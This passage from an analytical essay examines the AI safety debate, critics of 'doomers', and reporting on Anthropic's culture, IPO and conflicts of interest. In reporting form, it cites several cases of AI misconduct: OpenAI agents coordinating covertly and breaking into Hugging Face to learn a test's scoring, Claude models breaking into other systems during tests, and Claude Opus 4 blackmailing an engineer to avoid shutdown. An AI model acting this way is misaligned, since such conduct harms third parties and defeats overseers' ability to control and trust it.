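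OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood all published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

Critics who distrust METR because of its links to effective altruism can accept the main facts without relying on its report. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in. OpenAI admitted that its own agents were probably responsible, which was embarrassing for a company trying to sell them.

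The incident shows that current AI systems can take serious actions nobody asked for, that many copies can cooperate, and that a leading company can fail to notice. METR's account of the motive resembles instrumental convergence, since the agents broke into another company in pursuit of a mundane goal, a good score. Sankar's phrase "no rooting in a technical reality" is therefore wrong.

However, what the agents did in July is far from causing human extinction. They were taking a hacking test, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if they had been booking flights. People stopped them once they knew. To kill everyone, a system would have to resist being stopped and probably manage without the people who run power stations and chip factories. Nothing in the incident suggests that the agents could have done either, or that they aimed to hurt people.

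Careless security could also explain much of the incident. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that this was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter. Sceptics who think AI companies are sloppy and advocates who think capable systems are hard to control would both have expected accidents like these, so the break-in should raise a sceptic's estimate of the danger only somewhat. The motive METR found supports the advocates a little more, because a careless company with an obedient system would have had a leak without an attack.

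Some of the movement's critics cite technical evidence of danger without noticing that it undermines their own argument. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) dismisses Anthropic's warnings as "sci-fi". He then argues that the company is in no position to lecture others because Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs of a simulated shutdown test. Wilcox acknowledges that the test was artificial, but a model using blackmail to avoid being shut down is close to what science fiction predicted.

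The International Business Times article on Trump's order is mainly about Brandon Biggs, a Christian YouTuber whose prophecy about AI has no technical basis. He says that Satan is behind superintelligence and that it will help form the "mark of the beast". He bases this on visions, including one in which a barn owl landed on Elon Musk's shoulder. Other people can't examine these visions the way they can read OpenAI's report.

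Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* seems to get the balance about right. It notes that Coxon spent his formative years among London's rationalists, and it calls the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism absurd. It finds reason for pause in how many worried people come from this world, but adds that one can't conclude from the absurdity of the ideas that "AI is fine".

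### The Washington Post's report on Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. A few days later, The Washington Post published a long report on the company's culture by Nitasha Tiku, who had written about Stanford's AI safety students in 2023. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces the report's main passages.

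Tiku spoke to over a dozen people familiar with the company's culture, including current or former employees. They described a close-knit staff who call themselves "Ants" and believe they are working on the world's most urgent problems. Amodei leads them with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post says people inside the company treat certain beliefs as obvious and righteous: that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI, and that Claude might be conscious.

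Applicants to Anthropic go through a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager there texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The Post saw a screenshot of the message, so it is very probably real. But it reads like a joke, and one hiring manager's joke is weak evidence of what happens in the interview.

The remark changed as other outlets repeated it. Znews' Vietnamese article *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD* ("Inside the culture of a trillion-dollar AI company") first attributes the comparison to a candidate, but later says the recruiter sent the message. It also says that Anthropic selects staff for their absolute agreement with Amodei's vision, a much stronger claim than any in the passages Slashdot reproduces. In Sweden, Omni used the word "sect" in its headline, *Amodeis ”sekt*. Lichtenberg's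 point about cascades applies here too, since a reader who sees the word in three countries may think that three reporters independently found evidence of a cult.

The rest of the evidence varies in quality.

- Documents support some of it. Court records contain a 2022 memo in which Amodei told staff there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. He wrote this long before he had shares to sell to the public, which is a reason to think that he meant it.
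- One former employee, who left in 2026, described the attitude as "we're going to put on our capes". The company would accumulate great power, and because it was acting responsibly, acquiring still more power would be responsible too.
- Another former employee, according to Znews, said that Anthropic investigated a leak of Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East, and dismissed the person it identified as the source.
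- A rumour that staff worship Claude as a god is hearsay. Znews repeats it in a picture caption, from a commentator who says only that the rumour is going round.

Znews reports that Anthropic declined to comment. The former employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, so outsiders can't check their stories or find out whether they left on bad terms. But people who leave secretive companies often ask for anonymity, and several of the former employees described the same general atmosphere.

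### The same zeal as a commercial strength

Nine months earlier, in February 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist had described much the same culture as a business advantage. *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* calls Amodei the company's "high priest" and says that people close to it describe a cult-like atmosphere. Boris Cherny, a lead engineer, told the columnist that any of his colleagues would say they were there "to make AI safe".

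The column argues that this sense of mission helps Anthropic beat much larger rivals. Anthropic, which has about 2,000 employees, said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January alone. Its concern with safety had also made its models among the most honest on the market, according to researchers at Scale AI, which is backed by Anthropic's rival Meta. Businesses like to buy from a supplier they can trust. When Meta tried to hire Anthropic's researchers, it felt obliged to promise them that it would move away from releasing open models.

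The column may give the culture too much credit, because a company with a very good product will look well run whatever its staff believe. But the column's interpretation has caught on, and Meyer even recommends Anthropic's culture as a lesson for other companies in *Mission as Management*.

d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, uses the word to make the opposite point from Sankar's. His complaint is that Anthropic makes "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse while its share sale and the pace of its work bring one closer. Sankar calls people a cult for believing in the danger, and d'Ancona calls a company a cult for adding to it.

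Many of the traits that journalists describe are common in companies with a strong sense of mission.

| Trait | Is it usual elsewhere? | What is less usual at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about values | Yes. Many companies test for "culture fit". | One applicant said candidates had to read Amodei's essays first. |
| Long talks and essays by the founder | Yes | They cover the fate of humanity as well as the business. |
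| A nickname for staff | Yes. Google has "Googlers". | Nothing |
| Dismissing people who leak | Yes. Apple is known for it. | The reported leak was about the leader's opinions and not a product. |
| Founders who live together | Fairly common in start-ups | More than half of the founding team lived in one house at some time. |
| Belief that the company's growth is good for the world | Yes. Facebook spoke of "connecting people". | Staff also think the product could kill everyone. |
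| Belief that the product may be conscious | No | Senior people take it seriously and pay for research on it. |

The leak is less strange given that Amodei used to think aloud in front of his staff on Slack, trusting them to keep it to themselves, according to *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026). Such openness with employees is unusual for a leader, and it gives him more to lose when one of them talks. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei estimated in a podcast interview that he spends a third of his time, maybe 40 per cent, on the company's culture.

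The belief about consciousness looks most like religion. The Indian Express's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) describes months of private meetings between Anthropic and dozens of religious thinkers, many of whom had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Christopher Olah, a co-founder, wanted their help teaching Claude to be good. Rabbi Mois Navon, who wrote his dissertation on machine consciousness, came away thinking Olah and his colleagues related to Claude "like a conscious being".

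Whether a machine could be conscious is a serious philosophical question, and Anthropic consulted an Orthodox rabbi, a Hindu monk, and others about it. A sect sure of its own revelation would be unlikely to seek advice from so many rival authorities. But the company has a financial reason to make its product sound remarkable, and the nondisclosure agreements make it harder for outsiders to judge the discussions.

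The more worrying trait is the reasoning about power that the former employee described. Most companies want to grow, but people who believe that they are the responsible ones, and that humanity's survival depends on their being in front, start to see any rule that slows them down as dangerous, including their own safety rules. The same reasoning could excuse almost anything. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes a Bloomberg columnist who compared the company with Facebook, which kept invoking its mission after its own share sale while it found harmful new ways to keep people scrolling.

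Anthropic resembles a high-control group much less when it comes to doubt and departure. While leading one of its main safety teams, Hubinger said publicly that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Coxon left and denounced the company to an enormous audience, and colleagues publicly agreed with him, whereas members of a high-control group would have had to shun him.

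Few employees leave as Coxon did, though. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic reported "regrettable attrition", which usually means the loss of people a company wanted to keep, of 1 per cent over the twelve months to September, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal profile. Anthropic credits its culture, but a simpler explanation is that employees stayed because they were about to become rich. The Week reports that nearly all of them are now millionaires.

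Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that the culture interview includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, and that Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. By that account, the interview is partly meant to keep out people who care too little about the mission. In that sense Anthropic selects for belief, as the "cult" joke implies, but so do charities and political campaigns when they choose staff.

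### Who gains from which belief

In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) advises people who hear a frightening forecast to ask who is making it, what data it rests on, and who benefits if others believe it. These are good questions to ask about reassuring forecasts too.

Palantir sells the armed forces products built on other companies' AI models. Limits on how capable those models can be, or on what soldiers may do with them, could reduce its sales. Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang lent the president his phone. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic when it attacked the philosophy it associates with the company. These interests are at least as strong as those of a researcher with unvested shares, though they don't make Sankar wrong.

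Critics say Anthropic wants rules because they would benefit the company. Wilcox points out that it has lobbied for limits on selling advanced chips to China and raised suspicion about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with its paid ones. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative commentator Erickson describes the safety panic as regulatory capture, a company's attempt to get rules written for its own benefit.

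Some of Anthropic's allies have similar suspicions. A leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi doubts that the bill was clearly better than no bill. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the bill with other complaints, including that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe.

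Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money. The company had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, supported a California safety law and fought the Pentagon. thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them. The fight with the Pentagon is especially hard to explain as regulatory capture. According to Reason, the "supply chain threat" label would have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to stop doing business with Anthropic, and a company that only wanted friendly regulators would have signed the contract.

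Erickson also cites the investor David Sacks and Vice President JD Vance, who ask why anyone who believes that AI could end humanity would run an AI company. Amodei's answer, as The Week summarises it from The New York Times, is that less responsible people will build superintelligence first if he doesn't. This is consistent, but it is also very convenient for him, and all his competitors could say the same. The question doesn't apply to Coxon, who quit, or to campaigners who have never built AI.

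AI safety organisations also share donors. Compact says in a critical essay that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for many of the student groups, was an early backer of Anthropic and helps fund the Tarbell Center, which places AI reporters in newsrooms. Wilcox adds that a public relations firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Hiring a publicist doesn't make a warning insincere. But when a think tank, a journalist and a testing group with the same donor all raise the alarm, readers should not count them as three independent sources.

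The money also gives the movement an interest in the success of the companies it warns about. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, each pledged 80 per cent of their founding shares to charity, worth more than $17 billion apiece after the share sale. Pirate Wires estimated in August that public offerings by the big AI companies could release well over $100 billion in pledged donations. If much of that goes to AI safety, the salaries of the people whose job is to say when a company should stop will depend on that company's share price.
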